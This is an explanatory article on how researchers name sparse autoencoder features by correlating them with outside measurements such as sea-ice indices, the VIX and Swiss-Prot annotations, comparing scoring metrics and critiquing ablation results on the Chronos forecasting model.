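# Testing what sparse features mean by correlating them with outside measurements

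## Sparse features, their labels and the measurements used to check them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks down the internal activity of a larger one. For each input, it rebuilds that activity from a few active units, which researchers call features, out of a set that may hold thousands or millions. Many features are active on inputs that visibly share something, such as text in Arabic script or weather maps showing a tropical cyclone, and researchers give these features short descriptions called labels. To find or check a label, they often compare the feature with something that other people measured for other reasons, such as a stock-market volatility index, a record of storms, a diagnosis or an entry in a protein database. A feature that rises and falls with an index tends to be named after it, but it is harder to establish whether the name is accurate.

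The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Much of the early work was on language models, but researchers have since applied the technique to models of weather, proteins and financial markets, where outside measurements are plentiful.

### From a vector of activity to a few features

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector. A language model has one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, has one for each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe. Individual numbers in the vector, called neurons, seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean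 text. The paper explains this by superposition, in which a network can store more properties than it has neurons. Each property gets its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and the directions overlap a little. This works if only a few properties are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4, two equations do the work:

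z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the network's activity vector and b is a constant vector, learned in training. The encoder matrix E has one row per feature, so multiplying it by x − b gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. What remains is z, the list of activations. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus b. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the squared distance between x and x̂ small. (The k highest scores are almost always positive, and Gao and colleagues' code sets any negative ones to zero.)

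In a toy example, each vector has three numbers, there are five features, and k = 2. b is zero, each row of E equals the corresponding feature's direction, and the input is x = (3, 4, 6).

| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |

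The decoder computes 6 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 6), which matches the input exactly. For the input (3, 5, 6), the same two features are active, at 6 and 5.8, and the result is (3.48, 4.64, 6), with a squared error of 0.36. Features 1, 2 and 3 together could rebuild either input exactly, but k allows only two active features. Feature 4 is useful if the first two numbers often occur in a ratio of roughly 3 to 4. The learned features therefore depend on k and the training data as well as on the network.

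Real sets of features are much larger. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, split vectors of 1,024 numbers from Chronos, a forecasting model for time series, into 8,192 features with 64 active at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used up to about 34 million features for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with an average of fewer than 300 active per token.

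### How a feature gets a name

Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It gives each feature an index, a direction and an activation on every input, but no description in words. There is also no true explanation to compare a proposed description against, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, name as a basic difficulty in explaining features.

The most common way to name a feature is to read the text that activates it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues looked at the top twenty passages for each feature. For one feature, all twenty were about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it after the bridge. In a 2024 account of its labelling software, the research group EleutherAI shows a feature that most readers would label "idioms", since its examples include "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye".

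People can do this for a hundred features, but Kim and colleagues say a sparse autoencoder usually has 16,384 to 262,144, so language models now do most of the reading. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues record activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description. They then test the description by giving it to a model with a mix of passages and asking which ones activate the feature. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) takes the same approach with images, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to describe the stock charts that activate each feature of an image model.

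A feature's label depends on the examples used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples are clear but miss much of what else activates the feature, while sampling evenly across all activation levels can make them too vague to be useful. A label that is too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" got a high score because the scoring method barely penalised false positives. Newer protocols try to fix this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines top examples with weaker ones, has two language models test each other's descriptions, and includes near misses, where the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models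 with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose rival descriptions and test them on prompts designed for that purpose, which produced better labels than one-shot labelling. In most of these systems, however, a language model both writes and grades the description, and Kim and colleagues worry that its errors may go undetected.

The other way is to look for a variable that correlates with the feature but is measured or annotated independently of it. Such a variable is called an external indicator. External indicators for language are fairly simple. For example, Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, so Bricken and colleagues could score every token for Arabic script without using the feature. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their feature was active, and the correlation between score and activation was 0.74.

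*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) compares GraphCast features with the sea-ice index of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center and with maps on which volunteers marked tropical cyclones. *InterPLM* (2024) matches features of a protein model to annotations in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, along with the St. Louis Fed's index of financial stress and official US recession dates. Mishra instead generates artificial series with known trends, seasonal patterns and jumps, then correlates Chronos features with those properties.

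This second route matters more outside language. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that concepts in text can be described in text, whereas specialists disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a moving fluid. Using an indicator settles the question by adopting one definition, since somebody has already defined "cyclone" and drawn it on a map. But the search can then find only things people already measure. Gao and colleagues note the same limitation in their own tests against 61 known text properties, which rest on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

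### Three claims in one word

Suppose a forecasting model such as Chronos takes the recent history of a price and returns a range of possible futures. One of its features is labeled "volatility" because it correlates with the size of the swings in the series. (Mishra's procedure labeled 268 features in one middle layer "high volatility".) Someone who uses that label may mean any of three things.

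The weakest claim is association, which means that the feature's activation and volatility vary together in the data. A test on new series, some calm and some volatile, refutes this claim if the activation is no higher on the volatile ones.

Selectivity is the stronger claim that the feature follows volatility itself and not something that tends to accompany it. Volatile prices are often falling or contain one large jump, so a feature that followed falls or jumps would also correlate with volatility. One test is to turn every rise in a series into an equal fall and every fall into an equal rise. The size of the swings stays the same, so if the activation collapses, the feature was following the direction of the market. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this worry about their own best cyclone feature, which might only register strong rotation of the air at certain latitudes. Roy and colleagues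 concede that features matching the financial stress index may just encode the volatility of the model's inputs, which moves with the index.

A feature's use is what the rest of the network does with it. In a forecasting model, volatility should determine how wide the range of forecasts is. If the model uses the feature as volatility, then raising its activation by hand (steering) should widen the range, and setting it to zero (ablation) should narrow it. If the central forecast drops instead and the width stays the same, the model uses the feature, but as something else. A loss of accuracy alone is weak evidence for the label, because Mishra removed Chronos features one at a time in 392 experiments and the forecasts got worse every time. If nothing changes, that is evidence against use, but it is not conclusive. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic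 Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a network may carry the same information along several routes, so a feature it uses can be removed without visible harm.

Philosophers make a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. Under these criteria, a pattern of activity represents a property only if the system uses the information for its task and the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper rejects the second requirement, but that requirement suggests a useful check: when a volatility feature is wrongly high on a calm series, the forecast range should be too wide.

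A feature's association with a property does not show that the network uses the feature, because the autoencoder learns only from the network's activity. Bricken and colleagues observe that its features could in theory reflect structure in the training data that has no bearing on what the network does, so they tested separately whether the Arabic feature makes Arabic output more likely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point with a toy network whose true features are known in advance. Even when every learned direction matches a true feature, the match is a correlation and does not establish whether editing the direction changes the output as the label implies. In language models, features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026).

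A feature's role can also be clear from its effect on the output but almost impossible to see in the input. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on a jumble of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and the language model asked to describe it found no pattern. However, the feature's direction pushed the network towards "she", "her" and "herself". Reading examples of the text that activated the feature would not have produced the right name.

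Some terms in this literature blur these distinctions. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, say that a feature has high "specificity" when the named concept is usually present while the feature is active. This is a demanding standard, but it still measures association, so a feature can meet it while tracking a correlate of the concept if the two nearly always occur together.

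### What correlational labels are good for

A rough label is enough for searching. MacMillan and Ouellette had 4,096 features, too many to study each map closely, so they narrowed the search to those with a strong yearly cycle. They found one feature that tracks Arctic sea ice and another that tracks Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent. They note that they show "only correlation", but the result is still a good lead for further research.

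Labels also help with sorting. *When Price Charts Rhyme* reduces thousands of chart features to 30 and groups them into 11 recurring visual patterns that a person can take in. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats labelled features as a general tool for analysing collections of text, for instance to find properties that tend to occur together. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description as a hypothesis, and think sparse autoencoders are most worthwhile when a reusable set of descriptions helps people discover things they were not looking for. A wrong hypothesis at this stage wastes only the time it takes to test it.

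People mostly want to know how a model uses these features. Kim and colleagues built their software for researchers who inspect features before safety audits. Roy and colleagues had European transparency rules for financial AI in mind, and MacMillan and Ouellette hope to learn whether a weather model has picked up real physics and can be trusted on extreme events. Correlations can't answer these questions, but they can be computed for every feature at once, at a few hundred dollars per million features, while an intervention requires running the model again with each feature altered. The wording adds to the problem, because "correlates at 0.7 with an index of market stress" is awkward and gets shortened to "the stress feature" after a page or two.

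The slide is more serious with labels such as "deception". Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the wider pattern as a loop in which people over-interpret features, strong claims pass weak checks, and those claims influence the choice of the next dataset. Roy and colleagues went through part of this loop. An earlier version of their study presented five findings about how a market model represents rising and falling markets. The findings had passed the conventional sanity checks, but they withdrew all five after running stricter controls.

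## How the match between a feature and an indicator is measured

An association score summarizes thousands or millions of activations in one number. Before computing it, researchers must decide which activations to pair with which value of the indicator and, for many scores, how strong an activation must be for the feature to count as active. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two features.

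### Matching the units and choosing a cutoff

A feature in a protein model has an activation for every amino acid, but a database entry may apply to the whole protein. Similarly, a feature in GraphCast has an activation for every point on the mesh, while a sea-ice index has a single number for the whole Arctic. One way to compare them is to pool the activations into one number by taking the average, the maximum or the share above zero. Suppose a protein has 300 amino acids. One feature has an activation of 0.9 on three of them and zero elsewhere, and another has 0.05 on all 300. The first has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.05), but the second has the higher average (0.05 against 0.009). The maximum makes sense for something local, such as a binding site, and the average for something spread out, such as ice cover.

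The other way is to copy the indicator to each smaller unit, as *InterPLM* does when it turns protein-level annotations into annotations of single amino acids. A feature that is active only at the important site then scores lower because it is inactive on the rest of the protein.

Scores that count hits and misses also need a cutoff above which the feature counts as firing. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) treat any activation above zero as firing. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use a fixed top share of activations, such as the strongest 5%. InterPLM rescales each feature so that its highest activation across 50,000 proteins is 1, then tries cutoffs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

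### What each score rewards

If the indicator is a quantity, such as the VIX, the usual score is a correlation. Write aᵢ for the feature's activation on input i, cᵢ for the indicator, and ā and c̄ for their averages. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²]

The Pearson correlation measures how closely a feature and an indicator follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Extreme values affect it heavily, so a single crash could account for most of a feature's correlation with the VIX. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula after replacing each value with its rank, so it measures how closely the two orderings agree, even if the relationship is curved.

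If the indicator is a yes-or-no concept, such as "this amino acid is in a zinc finger", every input falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an input where the feature fires and the concept is present. In a false positive (FP) the feature fires without the concept, in a false negative (FN) the concept is there but the feature is silent, and in a true negative neither is present. Then

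precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that occur on inputs with the concept, so it falls when the feature fires on other inputs. Recall is the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature fires, so it falls when the feature misses some of them. F1 is high only if both are high.

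AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing an activation cutoff. It is the probability that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

Enrichment among top activations is the concept's share of the strongest activations divided by its share of all inputs. It rises as more of the strongest activations fall on the concept, and weaker activations don't affect it. A similar ratio can be calculated for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, using all the tokens on which it was active. Arabic made up 81% of those tokens but only 0.13% of all tokens, a ratio of about 620.

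### Two imperfect features

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs contain some concept. Feature A fires on 10 inputs, all of which contain the concept. Feature B fires on 500, including all 100 that contain the concept. To keep the arithmetic simple, each activation is either 1 or 0.

| Score | Feature A | Feature B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.20 | A |
| Enrichment where the feature fires | 10 | 2 | A |
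| Recall | 0.10 | 1 | B |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.33 | B |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.33 | B |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.78 | B |

AUROC compares each concept input with each non-concept input and counts a tie as half. Feature A is more active on the concept input in 10% of pairs and ties in the rest, so its AUROC is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. Feature B is more active on any concept input than on the 500 non-concept inputs where it is silent, and equally active on the other 400, so its AUROC is (500 + 200) / 900 = 0.78.

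If the concept is "kinase" (a type of enzyme), feature A might respond to one small family of kinases and feature B to enzymes in general. The label is too broad for A and too narrow for B. A is better for finding a few certain examples of kinases, and B is better for making sure none are missed. Correlation hardly distinguishes the two features, but reporting precision and recall together does, because A has high precision and low recall and B has the opposite.

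F1 gives the same score to feature A, which has no false positives, and to a feature that fires on every input and so carries no information about the indicator. The second feature has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.18.

Precision and F1 can also depend on the share of test inputs that contain the concept. If the test set has equal numbers of inputs with and without it, feature B's precision rises to 0.69 and its F1 to 0.82, while feature A's F1 stays at 0.18. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) use balanced sets in *ProtSAE*. For each of 15 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of protein functions, they collect 5,000 sequences with the function and 5,000 without it, then rank features by F1. The balance is the same for every autoencoder they compare, so it doesn't by itself favour any of them. But the F1 values would usually be lower on a natural sample,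 where most proteins lack any given function.

### Matching protein features to Swiss-Prot

Much of the later work on proteins follows InterPLM's approach. InterPLM splits each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model with 320 neurons per layer, into 10,240 features and compares them with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts.

Ordinary recall works badly for this. One feature fires on two fixed positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain (a domain is a stretch of protein that forms a distinct unit). It has perfect precision on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, but the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the recall is 0.011 and the F1 about 0.02. InterPLM therefore keeps precision per amino acid but changes recall to

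recall = domains with at least one true positive / all domains

The feature fires in every domain, so its recall and F1 both become 1. The same change would raise feature A's F1 from 0.18 to 1 if the concept's 100 inputs came in ten blocks of ten and A fired once in each block.

This seems right for a feature that detects a domain by one telltale position, but it loses some detail. In one group of kinase features, each peaks at a slightly different place around the site where the reaction happens, and a label for the whole domain would hide those differences.

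For each pair of a feature and a concept, InterPLM keeps whichever of the five cutoffs gives the highest F1. The label then describes the feature above that cutoff, and weaker activations may mean something else. Trying five cutoffs also makes it more likely that a pair will score well by chance. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use a small validation set of neurons to choose the top share that works best for each score. This makes a chance fit less likely, but they note that one cutoff is unlikely to suit every neuron.

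To guard against lucky matches, InterPLM uses 25,000 proteins to find pairs with an F1 above 0.5 and another 25,000 to check that they stay above it. In the best layer, 2,548 features passed, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The features covered 143 different concepts and the neurons 15, and features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched none. (The methods section counts pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts may appear twice in the 2,548. This would also explain why the paper says elsewhere that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features.)

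A list of matched labels can hide large differences between features that share a label. InterPLM describes three features labeled "TonB-dependent receptor beta-barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors, while the other two also fire on other beta barrels, which makes them real cases of feature B.

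Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same F1 to a much larger model, with activations rescaled to between 0 and 1. Features of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 matched 233 of 476 concepts, while features of the 8-million-parameter version matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The number of features was the same in each case, so the larger model probably represents more of these concepts in a form that an autoencoder can separate. Counts from different papers are hard to compare, though. InterPLM used different autoencoders and a different list of concepts, and it reported 143 concepts for the same small model on which Parsan and colleagues found at most 95.

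All of these scores rely on the database being complete, which it isn't. InterPLM found a feature that fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so the apparent false positive was a gap in Swiss-Prot. A second feature similarly identified unannotated peptidase S1 domains.

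Gaps like these lower precision. If Swiss-Prot had annotated only half the instances of a concept, chosen at random, a perfect feature would have a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. But if every false positive were explained as a missing annotation, false positives could never count against a feature's label. The Nudix case is convincing because a second database confirms it. InterPLM also proposes new binding sites in a group of sugar-transferring enzymes, but says these still need validation.

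A feature with a low Swiss-Prot score can still be easy to describe. InterPLM had a language model describe 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. The accuracy of these predictions correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

### The highest F1 as an interpretation

Makelov and colleagues label each feature with the property from a list that matches it with the highest F1. They study GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They take features from the parts of the network that handle this task and compare them with properties of the sentence, such as who receives the object, who gives it and which name comes first. They also test combinations of properties,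 including groups of up to ten names, or thirty for autoencoders trained on general web text.

Most of the evaluations require an F1 of at least 0.8. An F1 of α guarantees that precision and recall are both at least α / (2 − α), so at 0.8 neither is below about 0.67. The high threshold also helps exclude trivial matches, because a feature that always fires can reach 0.8 only if the property holds for at least two thirds of the inputs.

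The F1 score ignores how strongly a feature activates, so a feature that is weakly active everywhere and strongly active only on the property gets a low score. Partial matches also score low. A feature with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 has an F1 of about 0.04, even though its activations give some information about the property.

A version of this problem appears in their own results, where the autoencoders often split the order of the two names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of sentences with the same order and had no clear meaning of its own, and the sets overlapped little. If each of ten features fired on a different tenth of the examples with a property, and on nothing else, each would have an F1 of 0.18, like feature A. Selecting features by F1 would reject all ten, although together they cover the property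 perfectly.

The list of candidates is another limit, and Makelov and colleagues call it the central one in their work. People choose the properties, and a different list might fit the model equally well. A longer list would only partly help because, as they point out, the label with the best possible F1 is "the inputs on which this feature fires". A useful label therefore also has to be simple, and simplicity is harder to define. A group of ten names chosen to fit a feature partly just restates when the feature fires. Still, the interpretations were not arbitrary. With autoencoders trained on this task, keeping only the features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

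### Do the scores notice a bad label?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores used to measure this match. They begin with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet". Both "pet" and "animal" have perfect precision, because they apply to every picture that activates the neuron. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" have perfect recall, because the neuron fires on every picture they apply to. Of the four labels, only "pet" has a perfect F1.

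They turned this into two tests of 18 scores, using neurons and other units from vision and language models. In the missing labels test, they start from the best label for a unit and delete half of its positive examples at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random positives until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall both times. The table gives the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall". The table keeps the definitions given earlier.)

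| Score | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |

To pass, a score needed more than 90% in both tests and in a matching pair of simulations. Five scores passed, including Pearson correlation and F1. Recall scored 45.7%, roughly what chance would produce, because deleting labels at random raises it about as often as it lowers it. Enrichment was not among the 18 scores tested, but it equals recall divided by the share of inputs on which the feature fires. For a given feature and cutoff, it therefore ranks labels exactly as recall does and has the same weakness.

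AUROC is poor at detecting labels that are too narrow, because most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature matches a concept perfectly, and half of the label's positive examples are then marked negative. AUROC drops by 0.026 if the concept was present in 10% of inputs, but by only 0.0003 if it was present in 0.1%, because the new false positives are then a tiny share of all negatives. F1 drops by a third in both cases. Sparse features are often active on far fewer than 1% of inputs, so an AUROC of 0.99 is weak evidence about whether the label is too narrow.

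Spearman correlation may do better on sparse features than the table suggests. Most activations of a sparse feature are exactly zero, so the score depends on how ties are ranked. If tied inputs share an average rank, Spearman and Pearson are identical whenever both the feature and the concept are either on or off. The two scores differ in Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations of on-off neurons, so their version of Spearman must rank ties in some other way.

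Sampling can make a good metric less reliable. To save money, many studies compute correlations on a sample that is half top activations and half random inputs. With 25 of each, Pearson correlation detected an overly broad label for only 60% of units. A few random inputs seldom include the cases that would show the label is too broad, so the score behaves much like precision. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both scored written descriptions on samples of this kind.

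Random additions and deletions are a crude model of real mistakes, but the results were much the same when Oikarinen and colleagues used real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They also tested which scores pick out the correct label when it is known, mostly for neurons in a network's final layer, where each neuron stands for one category, and Pearson correlation did best. They warn that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently, and that passing their tests is only a minimum requirement.

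Recall and AUROC are still worth keeping even though they can't detect a label that is too narrow, because, for the same reason, randomly missing annotations have almost no effect on them. F1 and Pearson correlation detect the narrow label but also penalise the feature for gaps in the database. When recall is high and precision is middling, the label may be too narrow or annotations may be missing, and someone has to look at the unannotated inputs on which the feature fires, as InterPLM did with the Nudix box.

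## What a labelling threshold does

Researchers must choose how high a correlation has to be before they use it to label a feature, and that choice can leave most features unnamed. In Mishra's study of Chronos, an automatic rule named fewer than a fifth of almost 50,000 features and labelled the rest "unknown".

### Ten labels for 49,152 features

Mishra studied Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters. The model rescales each value in a time series, assigns it to one of 4,096 bins, and treats the bins as a language model treats words. An encoder with 24 layers, or blocks, reads the history, and a decoder with 24 more produces the forecast. Mishra trained a separate autoencoder with 8,192 features at each of six points in the model.

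Mishra's synthetic series supplied ten possible labels: upward and downward trends, upward and downward level shifts (sudden jumps to a new level), high and low frequency, high and low volatility, seasonality, and noise. Each feature got the label of the property it had the highest Pearson correlation with. If that correlation was below a cutoff, the feature was labelled "unknown". The paper doesn't give the cutoff or the number of synthetic series.

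| Point in the network | Features with a label | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 5 | 4.9% | High frequency (97) |
| Encoder block 11 | 25.8% | Upward level shift (1,024) |
| Encoder block 23 (last) | 59.8% | Seasonality (1,439) |
| Decoder block 11 | 3.1% | Low frequency (83) |
| Decoder block 11, where the encoder's output enters | 4.2% | Seasonality (91) |
| Decoder block 23 (last) | 5.5% | Low volatility (94) |

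The classifier labelled 8,462 features (17.2%). An earlier version had labelled 15.3%, so changing how it handled direction, such as up or down, added more than 900 labels.

Mishra uses these counts to infer a hierarchy in which early layers pick up local frequencies, the middle of the encoder detects changes, and the last encoder block holds the richest set of concepts.

### What the 392 ablations measured

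Mishra then tested whether Chronos uses its features, using a standard set of readings from electricity transformers. In each test, Mishra set one feature's activation to zero, decoded the result and put it back into Chronos. Mishra measured the harm by the rise in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with what happened and is lower for better forecasts. All 392 of these ablations made the forecasts worse.

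| Encoder block | Ablations | Mean rise in CRPS | Standard deviation | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 5.12 | 26.32 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 6.95 | 38.61 |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.07 | 11.65 |
| 23, longer run | 200 | 2.37 | 0.03 | 2.44 |

These experiments test the features' importance, not their labels. In the short runs, Mishra chose features by the size of their decoder directions, regardless of their labels, and in every run Mishra measured only the overall error.

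They also may not measure the importance of single features. In the longer run, the harm was the same to within about 1% whichever of the 200 features Mishra removed. It would be odd for all 200 to matter so equally. A more likely explanation is that most of the harm came from the autoencoder itself, though this is only an inference.

An autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, so the original activity is x = x̂ + e, where e is the error. If feature j has activation zⱼ and direction dⱼ, then decoding after the ablation gives

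x̂ − zⱼdⱼ = x − e − zⱼdⱼ

The ablation therefore removes the error term e from Chronos as well as the feature. If removing e alone worsens the result by about 2.37, every ablation will look harmful, even that of a feature that was never active.

The cumulative tests fit this explanation. In the longer run at block 23, Mishra removed features one after another, and the CRPS went from 3.59 with one feature gone to 3.58 with 200 gone. If removing the first feature had raised the CRPS by 2.37, the untouched model would score about 1.2, and the next 199 removals would not have raised it further. Redundancy between features would usually produce the opposite pattern, with little harm from one removal and a lot from many. The starting points of the short runs are suggestive too. With one feature removed, the CRPS was 7.05 at block 5, 2.61 at block 11 and 3.62 at block 23, although the untouched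 model should score the same in all three runs.

Mishra explains block 23 differently, proposing that it contains features that help with other kinds of series but worsen forecasts on transformer data. This could explain why removing 64 features in the short run improved the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73, but not why every single removal had nearly the same penalty.

Mishra doesn't report a run with the reconstruction swapped in and no feature removed, which would show whether the swap itself causes the constant harm. The "original" score may already include the reconstruction, in which case the harm has another cause. Swapping also can't fully explain the results in the earlier layers, where removing 64 features together raised the CRPS from 2.61 to 25.32 at block 11 and from 7.05 to 21.54 at block 5. Even there, the single-feature numbers look unreliable. Removing one feature at block 11 supposedly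 raised the CRPS by 38.61, which is more than the total error with 64 features removed. Mishra warns that the short runs, with 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each, are statistically limited.

Other studies of forecasting models found much less sensitivity. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed the contributions of whole layers from five models, including Chronos, and found that each could lose at least one layer without much damage. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) multiplied each of a forecaster's ten most active features by five, which moved the forecasts by only 0.031 on average and 0.061 at most. The models, edits and error scales differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither result suggests that removing a feature should nearly always make the forecasts much worse.

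The problem is easy to avoid by keeping the error term in interventions, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) do for language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* An ablation then only subtracts zⱼdⱼ from x.

### Close runners-up and the "unknown" pile

If a Chronos feature had a correlation of 0.52 with upward level shifts and 0.50 with upward trends, Mishra's rule would label it "upward level shift" and drop the other correlation. With 200 series, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a new batch could easily reverse the order. The two properties are also hard to tell apart, because a series that jumps once, halfway through, has a correlation of 0.87 with a straight rising line.

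The counts at encoder block 11 suggest that this may be a real problem. There, 1,024 features are labelled "upward level shift" and fewer than ten "downward level shift". Mishra calls this part of the network a change-detection hub, but a general change detector should respond to downward shifts too. Perhaps many of these features respond to something that accompanies an upward shift, such as high recent values. Publishing the second-highest correlation for each feature would at least show how many labels were chosen by a small margin.

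A feature with a clear meaning can also be labelled "unknown". Feature A, which fired on a tenth of the inputs with its concept and on nothing else, had a correlation of just 0.30. A Chronos feature that responds only to level shifts near the end of a series could score as low. A feature that fires only when a series has both a trend and a seasonal pattern would also have a correlation of 0.30 with each property if each occurred independently in a tenth of the series. With a cutoff of 0.4, both features would be "unknown". If each synthetic series had only one property, the feature that needs both might never fire.

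Some of the most interesting features may fall below the threshold. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, compared features of two image models with the categories that volunteers use to classify galaxies in the Galaxy Zoo project. They found features for dust lanes in galaxies seen edge-on and for elliptical galaxies with bluer companions, neither of which is in the project's list of questions. They suggest that a feature the existing categories can't predict may be new to astronomers, but it may also be a mixture of several things, and a low correlation doesn't show which.

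### Comparing layers

The cutoff affects how many features in a layer get labels, and it can also change how the layers rank. Suppose every feature in layer A has a highest correlation of 0.35, while in layer B a third of the features reach 0.6 and the rest only 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.3, all the features in layer A and a third of those in layer B get labels. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 removes every label from layer A and leaves layer B's labels unchanged.

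In Mishra's comparison of layers, 4.8%, 23.3% and 54.0% of features were active at all at encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, and 4.9%, 25.8% and 59.8% got labels. (A feature that never fires has no correlation with anything, yet the labelled share is slightly higher each time, so Mishra presumably counted active features on different data.) Nearly every feature that fired seems to have got a label. If so, the cutoff excluded very little, and the last encoder block seems richer in concepts mainly because more of its features fire. Most of the "unknown" features at block 5 would then be inactive, with no meaning to discover.

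Researchers can check this kind of dependence by repeating the count with other cutoffs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) counts how many features in each layer of several language models pass three cutoffs. Moving the cutoffs between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their reference distributions mostly preserved the ranking of layers (the rank correlation with the original profile was at least 0.878). This supports claims about which layers have more such features, but not about how many there are.

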